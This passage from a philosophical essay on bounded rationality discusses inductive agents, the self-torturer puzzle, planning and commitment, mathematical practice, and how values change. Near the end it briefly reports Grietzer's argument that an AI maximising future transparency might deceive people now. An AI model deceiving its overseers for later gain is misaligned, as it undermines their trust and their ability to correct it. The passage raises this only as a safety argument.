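The agent can keep rejecting the third hypothesis because following it earns less than it promises. Following the second earns slightly more than it promises, so after some point the agent's estimate must never be below 0.099. The same holds for any other promise below 0.10, such as 0.0999. By the first condition, the agent's rewards must on average be at least as high as these estimates, and the only way to average 0.10 is to buy the ticket in almost every round. The agent thus learns to value the ticket at 0.10 without assigning a probability to any digit.

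The conditions also solve the puzzle about the agent's own program. A hypothesis that recommends the first option and promises a reward of 0.5 always keeps its promise, so the agent must average at least 0.5. Since the second option yields 0 whenever the agent takes it, the agent learns to take the first in almost every round, without having to work out what the second would have yielded.

### An auction among hypotheses

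Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent. In each round the hypotheses bid for control, and none can bid more than it has. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that overestimates its rewards therefore runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance that adds up without limit over time, so a bankrupt hypothesis can eventually bid enough to be tested again. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so these tests add less and less to the agent's overestimates.

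In one version, the allowance of the ith hypothesis in round n is 1/(n × i²). Over the first million rounds, the allowances of all the hypotheses add up to about 24. The agent's total overestimate cannot exceed this sum, so its average overestimate over those rounds is less than 0.00003 per round. The agent may still take a very long time to find the best hypothesis.

The agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. If it had no more time than they do, one of them could predict the agent's choice in each round, recommend a different one and promise the highest possible reward. The agent would never follow this advice and so would never test it. The auction needs only a little extra time, but no agent of this kind can adequately test every program that runs as fast as it does.

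The agent could also learn when computing is worth its cost. Suppose someone repeatedly offers the bettor such tickets, and one of her options is to compute the digit and then decide, with the cost of computing deducted from her reward. If computing costs 0.50, a hypothesis that recommends it can promise almost 0.42 and deliver it, so she learns to do at least that well. (The amounts have to be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, but this doesn't affect the comparison.) If computing costs 1.00, she learns to buy without computing. This nearly answers Savage, and it avoids the regress of deciding how to decide because she tests ways of thinking instead of calculating their value. The answer is incomplete because the time the auction itself takes isn't deducted from her reward.

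### When two such agents play each other

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider two of these agents playing a game repeatedly, each caring only about its reward in the current round. They prove that any such agent averages at least the reward it can guarantee itself with a fixed choice. In the prisoner's dilemma of the last section, a player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. They also prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their guaranteed rewards, some pair of these agents comes as close to that pattern as one likes in the long run.

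Two agents can therefore learn to cooperate almost all the time and average nearly 3 each. Some familiar learning methods cannot do this. For example, a player who always picks the best reply to her partner's past moves ends up defecting.

Cooperation depends on what happens when the agents test defection, not on threats about later rounds, which they ignore. Suppose that a player earns 3 by cooperating and that a hypothesis recommends defecting, which it predicts will earn 3.1. She can keep rejecting the hypothesis only if defection earns less than 3.1 on average in her tests. Defecting earns 4 if her partner cooperates and 1 if he defects, so he must defect in at least 30 per cent of the rounds in which she tests defection. If the tests are rare, they hardly lower anyone's average.

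But the two conditions don't make the players' tests coincide like this, and the theorem only establishes that some pairs of agents have tests that do. Other pairs end up defecting almost all the time, and still others settle on a pattern in which one player averages 3.5 and the other 1.5. The theorem shows that cooperation is compatible with this kind of rationality, but it is little help in predicting what two particular agents will do. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies of the agents' moves approach those of a Nash equilibrium.

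### Judging a course of reasoning

In the standard theory, each choice is either optimal or not. Garrabrant et al. and Oesterheld et al. instead judge an infinite series of beliefs or choices, of which no single one has to be optimal. A bettor who paid 9 for each of her first billion tickets and bet sensibly after that could meet both standards.

Russell and Subramanian also stopped judging single decisions, but their bounded-optimal program does as well as possible over the situations it will actually face. If the machine runs for a week, only its performance in that week counts. Finding this program may be intractable. An inductive agent is easier to construct and needs no advance knowledge of its environment, but its guarantees apply only in the long run.

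This makes the inductive standards useless as descriptions of people. We could test the traveller's β by changing the taxi fare, but no record of a person's bets, however long or foolish, could show that she isn't a boundedly rational inductive agent, because she might improve later. To use the theory, a psychologist would have to commit to a particular method of learning, such as the auction with a stated set of hypotheses and allowances, and predict how fast people improve.

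They are more useful as standards for methods of reasoning, because they rule out any method that would keep making the same detectable mistake forever. A short record can still mislead, though. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a series of claims in which the first depends on whether one remote digit of pi is even, the next 10 all depend on a second digit, the next 100 on a third, the next 1,000 on a fourth, and so on. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each claim a probability of 0.5. If the fourth digit is even and the fifth is odd, 1,000 claims in a row turn out true and the next 10,000 turn out false, so her probabilities look far too low and then far too high, even though they were reasonable throughout.

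Neither theory gives a price for the single ticket the original bettor is considering, but she can still use them indirectly. About one in ten of the digits computed so far is a 7, and she knows nothing that sets this digit apart. A method that prices such tickets at 1 has done well so far, so she has good reason to follow it and pay 0.80. If the digit is a 3, she loses her money. In Thorstad's terms, the procedure was right, although buying the ticket was not the best act.

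## How plans guide the self-torturer and the long project

The standards in the last section apply to an endless series of bets, so a bettor can make any one bet badly and still meet them. Writing a book or training for a race is also a series of choices, none of which matters much alone. But these series end, and the person then has to live with the result.

### A thousand steps too small to feel

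Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has settings from 0, which is off, to 1,000, and each step up increases the current by too little for him to feel. Once a week he can either leave the dial alone or turn it up one step and receive $10,000. He can never turn it down. At the start of each week he may try out other settings, so he knows how the higher ones feel.

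Every week, the self-torturer has the same argument for turning the dial up, which is that he will feel no worse than he does now and will be 10,000 dollars richer. If he accepts it every time, after about 19 years he has 10 million dollars and is in such pain that he would return all the money to have the device switched off. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, compares this to walking past a doughnut shop every day. One more doughnut makes practically no difference to a person's health, however many he has already eaten, but eating one on every walk does make a difference.

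The sensible course for the self-torturer is to turn the dial up for a while and stop before the pain gets bad. It is harder to explain why going all the way is irrational when every step looks like an improvement, and how refusing the next 10,000 dollars can be rational.

### A circle of preferences

The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give each setting a higher number than the one before and also give 0 a higher number than 1,000. His preferences therefore violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's ordering condition. He has all of these preferences from the start, so we can't explain the violation by supposing that he changed his mind along the way.

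A defender of the standard theory can reply that one of the preferences must be a mistake. Suppose the pain at setting n is as bad for the self-torturer as losing 20n² dollars.

| Setting | Money received | Money equivalent of the pain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| 250 | 2,500,000 | 1,250,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 500 | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 20,000,000 | −10,000,000 |

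On these figures he should stop at 250, because the next step would bring him 10,000 dollars but add pain equivalent to 10,020 dollars. This restores the ordering, but it means an increase in current he cannot feel is worse for him than losing 10,000 dollars. The defender can rightly point out that 200 and 300 feel different, so the steps between them must add something, but this doesn't show that any one step is bad enough to outweigh the money.

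The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman hold that, in a single choice between living at 250 and living at 251 with an extra 10,000 dollars, the self-torturer may take the higher setting. They hold the same for any two neighbouring settings. White agrees, and regards anyone who denies this as denying that there is a puzzle. Taking the money in a single choice does not seem irrational. If we agree, we have to give up the ordering condition, and not because of limited time or memory, since a self-torturer with unlimited computing power would have the same preferences.

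### What an intention does

Quinn advised choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it. In the standard theory, an earlier decision isn't in itself a reason for a later choice. The American philosopher Michael Bratman gave such decisions a larger role in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. In his planning theory, an intention settles what the agent will do, and the agent then reasons on the assumption that it will carry the intention out.

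Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent. Their starting point is that the world may change while an agent is still working out what to do. Plans reduce deliberation in two ways. A plan to read a certain book today gives the agent the definite problem of how to get the book. It also rules out options, such as spending the afternoon somewhere without the book.

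Plans are usually incomplete. Someone can decide to buy a book and work out later which route to take and how to pay. But her plans have to fit together. If she intends to spend all her cash at lunch, she has to plan to pay for the book some other way afterwards. Plans also coordinate her actions over time. She can arrange to collect the book on her way back from a lecture only because she can count on going to the lecture.

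In Bratman and colleagues' design, a filter discards options that conflict with existing plans, and the agent weighs only those that remain. A second mechanism, the override, lets some conflicting options through if they seem important enough. Without it, the agent would stick to its plans whatever it discovered. If the override let everything through, the agent would constantly reconsider its plans, which would then save it no deliberation.

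Their example is a repair robot that sets off to replace the picture tube in a faulty computer display. On arrival, it finds that someone has turned the contrast down. Reconsidering is worthwhile, since turning a knob is much cheaper than fitting a tube. In another case, the robot finds a spare tube of a slightly different kind. Suppose that comparing the two tubes takes 5 minutes, and that one time in ten the spare one saves 30 minutes of work. Reconsidering then gains the robot on average

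0.1 × 30 − 5 = −2 minutes,

so its override should ignore spare tubes. One time in ten it will miss a saving of 25 minutes. Bratman and colleagues argue that no design can avoid all such losses, because an override that catches more of the missed chances also causes more useless thinking. As with the mail sorter, the designer has to judge the rule by its results over many cases.

### Bold and cautious agents

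Researchers tested this idea in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent carries tiles to holes and avoids obstacles. Objects appear and disappear as the agent works, so a hole may vanish before the agent reaches it. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simple version to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. The bold agents did well when the world changed slowly, since the cautious ones wasted time reconsidering. When it changed fast, the cautious agents could do better because they noticed sooner that a plan had become pointless.

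Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports a larger experiment in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also needed fuel and scored more for matching the shapes of tiles and holes. The experiment combined 14 degrees of commitment with 11 rates of change and ran 51 trials of each combination. Each trial lasted long enough for the agent to move 80,000 steps. The table compares the most and least committed agents at six of the rates. The t value is the difference between their average scores divided by its estimated random error, so it measures how clear the difference is, not how large.

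| Rate of change | t value | Probability of such a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.12 | below 0.15 |
| 5 | 3.15 | below 0.0025 |
| 10 | 5.73 | below 0.0005 |
| 20 | 7.00 | below 0.0005 |
| 40 | 3.16 | below 0.0005 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.71 | below 0.25 |

The advantage of commitment itself also rose with the rate of change, then fell. In a slow world, few new options appear, and the agent has time to consider them all. As the world speeds up, the agent loses more by pausing to think, so ignoring options helps more. But the agent also completes fewer of its tasks in a faster world, so missing a good opportunity matters more. At the highest rate of change, both agents scored very poorly.

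Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack found no rate at which the least committed agent did better. The two experiments used different versions of the filter and different worlds, so their results need not conflict. Together they give good evidence that keeping to plans can help an agent whose thinking takes time, but the right amount of commitment depends on the agent and its world.

### People who keep to their goals

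People often keep to a chosen goal even when they could earn more by giving it up. One common explanation is the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue a project to avoid losing what they have already put into it. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly point out that people can become committed before they have put in anything. In a 2022 study by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz, adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later. Some learned the costs of each goal before choosing, and others only afterwards. Those who learned the costs afterwards strongly tended to keep their choice.

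In another experiment, participants moved step by step towards one goal while watching its value and those of the alternatives change. As they progressed, they increasingly ignored the alternatives, even when switching would have earned them more, but they still responded when their own goal lost value. More committed participants were also worse at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives. This is much like the robot's filter and override, since participants rarely considered rival options but still responded to problems with their current plan.

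Holton and colleagues suggest three ways in which such persistence could be useful:

- It saves thought. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore the ingredients for every other dish.
- It protects a decision from temptation. The cook is less likely to notice, or want, an expensive takeaway on the way home.
- It provides motivation. A person may join a football game for exercise or company, but once it starts she tries to score, which is a much clearer guide to her next move.

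If people persist to save thought, they should persist more when they have many alternatives, and if they persist to resist temptation, they should persist more when they expect to be tempted. Holton and colleagues say it is an open question whether people adjust their commitment to their circumstances. Until someone tests this, a simple bias that happens to be useful in some situations could also explain the results.

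### Keeping to a plan against one's present judgement

A policy of rarely reconsidering can work well on average and still be wrong in a particular case. In a review of Bratman's 2018 book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Millgram explains why this troubled Bratman. If an agent knows that reconsidering now would improve her choice, keeping to the plan looks like plan worship. She resembles someone who refuses to lie because lying usually does harm, even when she knows that a particular lie would do good.

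The robot has a good answer to this objection, because it can't know whether the spare tube is better without doing the thinking that the plan is meant to save. The self-torturer can't give this answer, because if he planned to stop at setting 250, he already knows when he gets there that he prefers 251, so reconsidering takes no effort.

Quinn replied that a reasonable plan still binds a person if he correctly anticipated all the facts when he made it, including what he would later prefer. Bratman argued that it is irrational to abandon a plan if one can foresee regretting that choice. He thought the self-torturer should expect regret, because keeping to his plan is his best chance of avoiding terrible pain. Tenenbaum and Raffman tested such answers with a person who plans to stop at 25, changes her mind when she gets there, and stops at 26. She has another $10,000 and feels no different,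 so it is hard to say what she did wrong. Bratman's argument works for people who can't trust themselves to stop one step later, but this person could trust herself to do so.

Bratman later added a different reason to keep to plans. Planning is central to how people govern their own lives, which most of us care about doing. This gives an agent a reason to follow her plan on each occasion, whatever the benefits of the general policy. Millgram doubts that enough people have this end for it to explain why agents in general should keep to their plans. Many people long to be swept away by passion, and many take jobs in which an employer can rearrange their lives. He also argues that a battalion commander who carries out someone else's orders without planning properly makes the same mistake as a person who runs her own life badly, so the same explanation should apply to both.

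White raises a more general problem for solutions that depend on a plan. Suppose the self-torturer never makes one. He assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, takes the money every week and ends up at 1,000. He has acted irrationally without breaking any rule against abandoning plans. We could blame him for failing to plan, but someone else without a plan who happened to stop at a sensible setting would have avoided the main mistake. Making a plan is good practical advice, but the lack of one doesn't explain what is wrong with going to 1,000.

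### A book that needs no particular morning

Tenenbaum and Raffman's explanation begins with the agent's end. Suppose a writer has 1,000 free mornings in which to write a good book. Working on 800 of them would clearly be enough, and working on 400 would clearly be too few. There may be no exact number in between at which enough becomes too few, partly because "a good book" has no exact meaning. She has to write on many mornings, but she can skip any particular one.

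In *Acting and satisficing*, Tenenbaum gives the example of Mary, who wants to run a marathon and also loves to sing. At any moment she would rather sing for one more second than go out to train, and one second makes no significant difference to her training. Each choice to sing is therefore reasonable. But if she sings at every moment, she never trains, and she would rather run a marathon than have any amount of extra singing. Tenenbaum concludes that her conduct as a whole can be irrational even though no single choice is.

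He therefore judges Mary from two perspectives. From the first, he considers each choice separately. She may do what she most prefers at that moment, but she may also train instead, because training is part of pursuing her long-term end. From the second, he considers the whole period and asks whether she used the permission to train often enough to achieve that end. If she never sang, she would fail at singing in the same way. The self-torturer's end, a life without too much pain, is similarly vague. No single turn of the dial defeats it, but he has to refuse the money at some point to achieve it.

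This defence of satisficing starts from ends that have no exact standard of "enough". Mary's ends require her to train enough and sing enough, but Tenenbaum argues that they may not determine a best combination of the two. The defence therefore does not require her to pass up something better for no reason, as Slote's house seller seems to do.

An optimiser could reply that Mary only appears to satisfice. She settles for less than the fastest possible marathon because she also wants to sing, and a utility function that included both ends would determine which mixture is best. Tenenbaum accepts that many apparent cases of satisficing are like this. But neither end determines how many hours of singing a faster marathon is worth. A theorist could construct a complete ranking by asking Mary about enough hypothetical trade-offs, but she may not have had such a ranking before the theorist asked.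 If her ends conflict, she has to revise them, and the rule that she should take the means to her ends doesn't specify how.

### Choosing the best plan once

The optimiser can also suggest that the self-torturer choose once among all 1,001 stopping points and keep to the best. If he values the settings as in the table, the best is 250. He then needs no special reason to keep to his plan, because when he gets there he still prefers 250 to 251. But if his preferences are circular, there is no best plan, because for every stopping point below 1,000 he prefers the next one up, and he prefers 0 to 1,000. The suggestion therefore works only if we assume he lacks the circular preferences that created the puzzle.

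The philosopher Erik Carlson proposed another rule, that the self-torturer should plan to stop at the highest setting he prefers to every lower one. Suppose he feels no difference between settings fewer than 50 apart, so he prefers the higher one, and uses the figures in the table to compare settings at least 50 apart. He then prefers 274 to every lower setting. He is indifferent between 275 and 225, so Carlson's rule lets him stop at 275 too. But he prefers 226 to 276, and for every setting above 276 there is also a lower one he prefers. If he can't make such fine comparisons, he can consider only every fiftieth setting, and should then plan to stop at 250.

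White uses Carlson's rule without requiring anyone to make a plan. The self-torturer may turn the dial up only if that step could have been part of a plan he could reasonably have adopted at the start. He may therefore move from 274 to 275 but not from 275 to 276. If 275 and 276 were the only settings available, he could choose 276, because there would be no setting below 275 to compare it with. The rule applies only to choices that a person could have foreseen well enough to plan for, so it doesn't require us to consider hypothetical plans before everyday choices such as walking the dog.

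Tenenbaum and Raffman would not call the step to 276 irrational, since no particular step defeats the end of avoiding too much pain. White objects that their account doesn't specify when someone may turn down a better option for the sake of a vague project. He imagines a philosopher writing an article in an office near a leaking nuclear power plant. She could finish it at home, and staying would probably shorten her life considerably. Staying is plainly not made reasonable by the fact that the article is part of one of her projects. We might therefore require her to take any option that substantially advances one project when the alternative makes no appreciable difference to any. But this would also require the self-torturer to take the money every week.

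White's rule avoids this result and gives the self-torturer guidance at each step, which Tenenbaum and Raffman's account does not. But its exact stopping point, 275, is only as reliable as the preferences behind it. It depends on assuming that differences become noticeable at exactly 50 settings, and nobody's sense of pain is that precise. The writer has the same difficulty, because no fact about good books makes her 201st morning off worse than her 200th. She can still decide to write on four mornings out of five. Her end didn't require that exact number, but the plan lets her tell on any morning whether she is falling behind.

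## How a mathematician's ends take shape through the work

The writer with 1,000 free mornings had a vague but constant end, which was to write a good book. Mathematicians often begin with one question and come to care about others that nobody could have asked at the start. In *What is good mathematics?* (2007), the mathematician Terence Tao follows one such case over about 80 years.

If someone colours each of the numbers from 1 to 9 red or blue, some three evenly spaced numbers, such as 1, 5 and 9, will share a colour. (With only the numbers from 1 to 8, one can avoid this by making 1, 2, 5 and 6 red and the rest blue.) In 1927 Bartel van der Waerden proved a general version: if we colour all the whole numbers with finitely many colours, some colour contains evenly spaced runs of every length. His proof gave only enormous limits on how far one must look to find a run of a given length.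 Paul Erdős and Pál Turán wanted better limits, and wanted to know whether the prime numbers contain such runs. In 1936 they conjectured that any set containing a fixed share of the whole numbers, however small, has runs of every length.

Endre Szemerédi proved this in 1975. His proof did not improve van der Waerden's limits, because it used van der Waerden's theorem at two points. But it included a method for approximating any very large network by a simple one, which other mathematicians later used on many unrelated problems. Hillel Furstenberg then found a completely different proof by translating the problem into ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave in the long run. His translation raised a new question about which part of such a system controls how it returns to earlier states, and this became a major topic. Erdős and Turán could not have aimed to answer that question, because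 it made no sense until Furstenberg had done his work.

### What counts as good mathematics

Tao lists 21 kinds of good mathematics, including solving a major problem, building a theory, explaining a subject clearly, and finding a proof that is elegant, rigorous or useful to others. He sees no obvious way to rank all mathematics on a single scale. How much each quality matters also depends on the state of the field. A mature field may need systematic theory, while a new one may gain more from bold conjectures and rough analogies. Pursuing one or two qualities at the expense of the rest can ruin a field, as when its members keep finding shorter proofs of classical theorems without discovering anything new.

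An optimisation model can accommodate all this by letting the weight of each quality depend on the state of the field. But mathematicians would then need to know the right weights for every state in advance, whereas Tao thinks they have to keep debating and revising the weights. He also observes that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of other kinds, as Szemerédi's proof did. He tentatively suggests that there may be a single notion of good mathematics, with the 21 kinds as different routes to it.

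In The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026), Peli Grietzer argues that rational people do not have goals, in the sense of final outcomes they can value separately from the actions that lead to them. A mathematician cares what comes of her work, so she does not do it as a ritual. But if her work is only a means, it is hard to say what else the good of mathematics could be. Grietzer answers that she promotes excellent mathematics by doing excellent mathematics. He generalises this as "promote x x-ingly" and also applies it to friendship, art and honesty.

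### Scores that depend on later scores

Grietzer calls such an activity a practice. A practice is a network of actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources, in which actions that score highly by the standards reliably lead to more high-scoring actions. The link can fail in particular cases. If x(a) is the score of action a, his account of mathematics comes to two conditions:

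- An action scores highly partly because it builds on earlier high-scoring work and tends to bring about later high-scoring work that builds on it. High scores also tend to go with merits that are easier to judge, such as clear explanations and strong theorems.
- Among mathematical actions, those with the highest x(a) are also roughly the ones that most increase the expected total of future scores.

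The second condition depends on how the world works, and it may fail in some activities. Where it holds, a mathematician rarely has to choose between doing the best work now and doing the work that will lead to the most good mathematics later. Grietzer's exception is a billionaire who promises 100 billion dollars for mathematical research if a leading mathematician does some long division by hand. The restriction to mathematical actions is essential, because bribing journal editors might promote someone's favourite theory faster than proving theorems would.

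The standard is circular, since the score of today's work depends on the score of tomorrow's. This need not be a flaw. Suppose that a result's score is its own merit plus half the score of the work it leads to. A polished result with a merit of 4 that leads nowhere scores 4. A rougher one with a merit of 3 that leads to another like it, which leads to another, and so on, has a score s that satisfies

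s = 3 + s/2,

so it scores 6. Grietzer suggests that PageRank, Google's method of ranking a web page by the rank of the pages that link to it, could partly model how values support each other in this way.

If each result's own merit were 0, the only solution would be s = 0. A field where papers had no merit except that they led to more papers would therefore score 0, which seems right. But people must also judge the merits, and those inside a stagnating field may judge them badly for years. Grietzer offers his conditions as necessary for mathematical excellence, not as a complete definition. Tao relies on contact with other fields to correct a field that has gone wrong.

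Grietzer also thinks that people who reason about practices revise their values differently from optimisers. If we find that freedom reliably makes people healthier and more comfortable, an optimiser may conclude that freedom was only a means to health and comfort. Grietzer takes the same finding as evidence that freedom is worth valuing for itself, because it belongs to a whole whose parts support each other. Defenders of quantum physics do something similar when they cite its technological uses without implying that it matters only for those uses. But mutual support can't be enough, since money also promotes health, comfort and more money, and few people conclude that it is valuable in itself. Grietzer accepts that such causal links are probably not the full explanation.

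Tao's essay gives him only partial support. Tao writes of "our common goal of greater mathematical progress and understanding" and describes the choice of which qualities to favour as partly tactical, so one can read the essay as describing a single, very vague end that mathematicians make more precise as they go. Philosophers had discussed that possibility long before.

### Deliberating about ends

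Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate about what contributes to our ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. Decision theory likewise takes the utility function as given.

In 1962 the philosopher Aurel Kolnai replied that we do deliberate about ends, because the available means usually affect other things we care about. Suppose a mathematician can get a sharp limit from a 200-page calculation or a weaker one from a simple idea. To choose, she has to decide how much she cares about a sharp limit and how much about understanding. A defender of the optimisation model would say that her utility function already contains the answer, so Kolnai's argument works only if she had no exchange rate between the two beforehand, like Mary with her running and singing.

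David Wiggins, writing in the 1970s, pointed out that Aristotle's phrase for what contributes to an end covers more than causes. It also covers parts of the end and ways of making it specific. Someone who wants an interesting holiday mainly needs to work out what would count as one for her, rather than how to cause one. Erdős and Turán similarly turned a general wish to understand evenly spaced runs into exact conjectures. Felix Behrend then constructed fairly large sets that contain no run of three, which ruled out the most ambitious conjecture. A specification can therefore be better or worse, and people can find out that they chose a bad one.

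Henry Richardson proposed a test for specifications in his 1994 book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*. An agent should revise her ends so that they fit together and help to explain one another, and no end is immune from revision. Suppose a mathematician values rigour but wants to enter a new field where few proofs exist. She could specify rigour as always marking what she has proved and what she has only guessed, and then pursue both ends. She could also make her ends coherent by giving up research, and coherence rules this out only if she begins with some confidence that research is worth doing.

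This process never finishes for some ends. Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, describes a politician committed to serving his constituents. He keeps updating his idea of what serving them involves, changing his goals and even his principles along the way, and he never reaches a point where he has completely served them. Millgram thinks that responsible teachers and philosophers are in the same position. He also describes agents that choose new goals according to whether things are going well or badly. Such agents differ testably from agents with a single fixed goal. A social climber who cares only about his standing among the nobility has nothing left to pursue once a revolution abolishes it, while an agent guided by feedback can find something new. However, a drug that acts directly on the second agent's feelings can take over its goals.

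### Learning to value something

Wiggins and Richardson start from an end that the agent already has in some form. In her 2018 book *Aspiration*, Agnes Callard asks how someone can acquire a value that she does not yet have. A student who takes a class in music appreciation may want to love classical music but find it boring. She would be pursuing an end she already had if she attended only to get a good grade, and she can't yet properly see the value of the music itself. Callard holds that the student can act on a reason between these, a "proleptic reason", which the student knows is an immature grasp of a better reason she hopes to have later. Meanwhile, she might promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony.

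Callard contrasts aspiration with ambition, in which a person already understands the success she is after. Many people presumably come to mathematics through ambition, because they like winning competitions. Someone who later spends years looking for the right definition has learned to value something that competitions do not reward.

We could describe the music student as an optimiser whose end is to become a lover of music. If enjoyment were all she wanted, we would expect her to take a pill that made her enjoy whatever was playing. But a student who aspires to appreciate good music would want to know whether the pill helped her hear what is good in it. She can't specify exactly what that is, so her end remains partly open even when we describe her as an optimiser.

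Alternatively, the student's ends may stay the same, and she only learns what is valuable. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, tests this idea with a principle about belief. If I know that tomorrow I will be either 60 or 70 per cent confident of rain on Saturday, with equal chances, I should be 65 per cent confident today. On this principle, nobody can expect to become more confident on average. But the student does expect to value music more. She can reply that she already believes, on her teacher's word, that the music is good, and has yet to learn to enjoy it. The principle also has exceptions. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that he will soon believe he is floating in space, but he shouldn't believe it now. The student therefore needs some reason to trust her future judgement.

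### Doing what someone like me does here

Other critics of the optimising model leave out ends altogether. The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen proposed that people often decide by answering three questions: what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. They called this the logic of appropriateness, in contrast with a logic of consequences. A mathematician reviewing a paper at midnight may check one more lemma simply because that is what a reviewer does.

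*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) turns these questions into a computational model, which treats each person as if the brain contained a language model, a program that predicts how a text will continue. In one example, Alice's memory supplies "Alice is hungry" and "Alice likes to eat apples", and she sees an apple and a banana on the table. The language model predicts that Alice will eat the apple, and she acts out the prediction. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. The model of her surroundings contains no reward, and she does not compare the values of outcomes.

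Leibo and colleagues support this approach with norms that have no material consequences, such as which colour to wear to a funeral. Russian religious dissenters once suffered persecution for refusing to switch from two fingers to three when making the sign of the cross. Someone who cared only about material results would not mind how many fingers she used. But an optimiser who dislikes disapproval also has a reason to follow norms, so ordinary conformity fits both accounts. The dissenters are harder to explain as optimisers because they accepted severe punishment, although they may have valued their own group's approval or expected a reward from God.

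To separate the accounts, a researcher would have to change the role but not the consequences. She could ask mathematicians to check a paper for errors, telling some that they are reviewing it and others that they are helping a friend, with the same payment and privacy. If the two groups checked it differently, the logic of appropriateness would explain the difference more naturally. She would also have to specify the roles in advance, because we can explain any choice afterwards by finding some kind of person who would make it in some kind of situation. The general model is even more flexible, because Alice can ask herself what the rational thing to do would be, and so optimise. Leibo and colleagues do not claim to describe how people really are, and think that we can judge a theory only by its usefulness.

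### A utility function over whole histories

The most general way to defend the optimisation model is to assign utilities to entire histories of the world, including the agent's own actions. If a mathematician refuses to bribe an editor, histories that contain the bribe get a low utility. Some utility function of this kind fits any behaviour, as with the mouse that gets a reward for its own movements, so this defence alone doesn't predict what an agent will do.

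Grietzer accepts that one can redescribe any policy in this way, but he disagrees with the optimiser about what the function looks like. For an agent with goals in his sense, the value of a history hardly depends on whether she performs a particular action, if the rest of the history stays the same, whereas for someone engaged in a practice it does.

He even proposes a utility function for qualities such as honesty and kindness, which apply to everything a person does. It adds two parts. The first depends on the score of the present action, and the second depends on the expected total score of the agent's future actions. Both parts have upper limits, but the second part's limit is lower. For example, suppose that a mathematician finds an error in her published paper. Let the first part be the honesty of her response, from 0 to 10, and let the second be 3F/(F + 50), which is always below 3,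 where F is the total honesty she can expect from her later actions.

| Response | Honesty now | F | Two-part utility | Honesty now plus F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a full correction | 8 | 25 | 9.0 | 33 |
| Publish a shorter one and set up a routine for catching errors | 7 | 200 | 9.4 | 207 |
| Hide the error to keep a post where honesty will be easy | 0 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 1,000 |

Someone who maximised total honesty would hide the error. A mathematician who follows the two-part rule gives up a little honesty now for a large gain later, but she never chooses an action that scores 3 or more points below another available one. Once we fix the scores and the limits, a single choice could refute this prediction. It is also a prediction about someone who maximises expected utility. Grietzer's argument therefore counts against separating means from ends, but it does not show that we can't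 model people in practices as optimisers.

Grietzer himself applies the idea to AI. He claims that a system that pursued transparency transparently would be safer than one that tried to maximise its future transparency, because the latter might deceive people now in order to be open later. He argues for this claim but offers no experimental evidence.

### An end that governs the others

A second reply is that a constant end lies behind the changing ones. Pettigrew gives an example where this clearly works. He prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. On Monday, a friend asks which to deliver on Friday. He should ask for the chocolate, because he always wants to enjoy the taste. We can identify that end without looking at his choice, so the explanation has content.

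A constant end is much harder to find for Aneri, who has to choose between becoming a conservation officer and becoming a police officer. She currently values conformity only slightly more than directing her own work, so she would find police work frustrating. But she knows that police training would probably make her value conformity more, and the job would then suit her. The best candidate for her constant end is getting whatever she prefers at the time. If that were her end, she ought to take any job that would change her values so that it suited them even very slightly better than the alternative suits her current values. Pettigrew objects that this gives too little weight to what she values now.

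The constant end might instead concern her preferences. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values only seriousness but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, like his friend Gail. This explains why he spends time with her and predicts that he will stop once he reaches the balance he wanted. But preferences about preferences can change too, and we would then need a third level to decide between the old and the new ones. It is also unclear why the higher level should win a conflict, since Giang could remove the conflict just as well by giving up his wish to value frivolity more.

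The end that governs mathematicians' choices could be what Tao calls "progress and understanding". This end rules out some work, since Tao can describe fields that are active but make no progress. But nobody in 1936 could have concluded from this end alone that they should work on ergodic theory. If mathematicians would have counted any successful line of research as progress, the end explains their choices only in retrospect.

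### Weighing present and future values

Pettigrew wrote the book after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, which he thought might change his values. His own solution is to treat himself as a collective of past, present and future selves and average their values, giving each self's values some weight.

Suppose that the conservation job is worth 60 to Aneri by her present values, which she would keep if she took it. Police work is worth 30 by her present values and 64 by those she would acquire. If her present values have weight w and her later values have weight 1 − w, police work is worth

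30w + 64(1 − w) = 64 − 34w.

| Weight of present values | Conservation | Police |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 30 |
| 50% | 60 | 47 |
| 10% | 60 | 60.6 |
| 0% | 60 | 64 |

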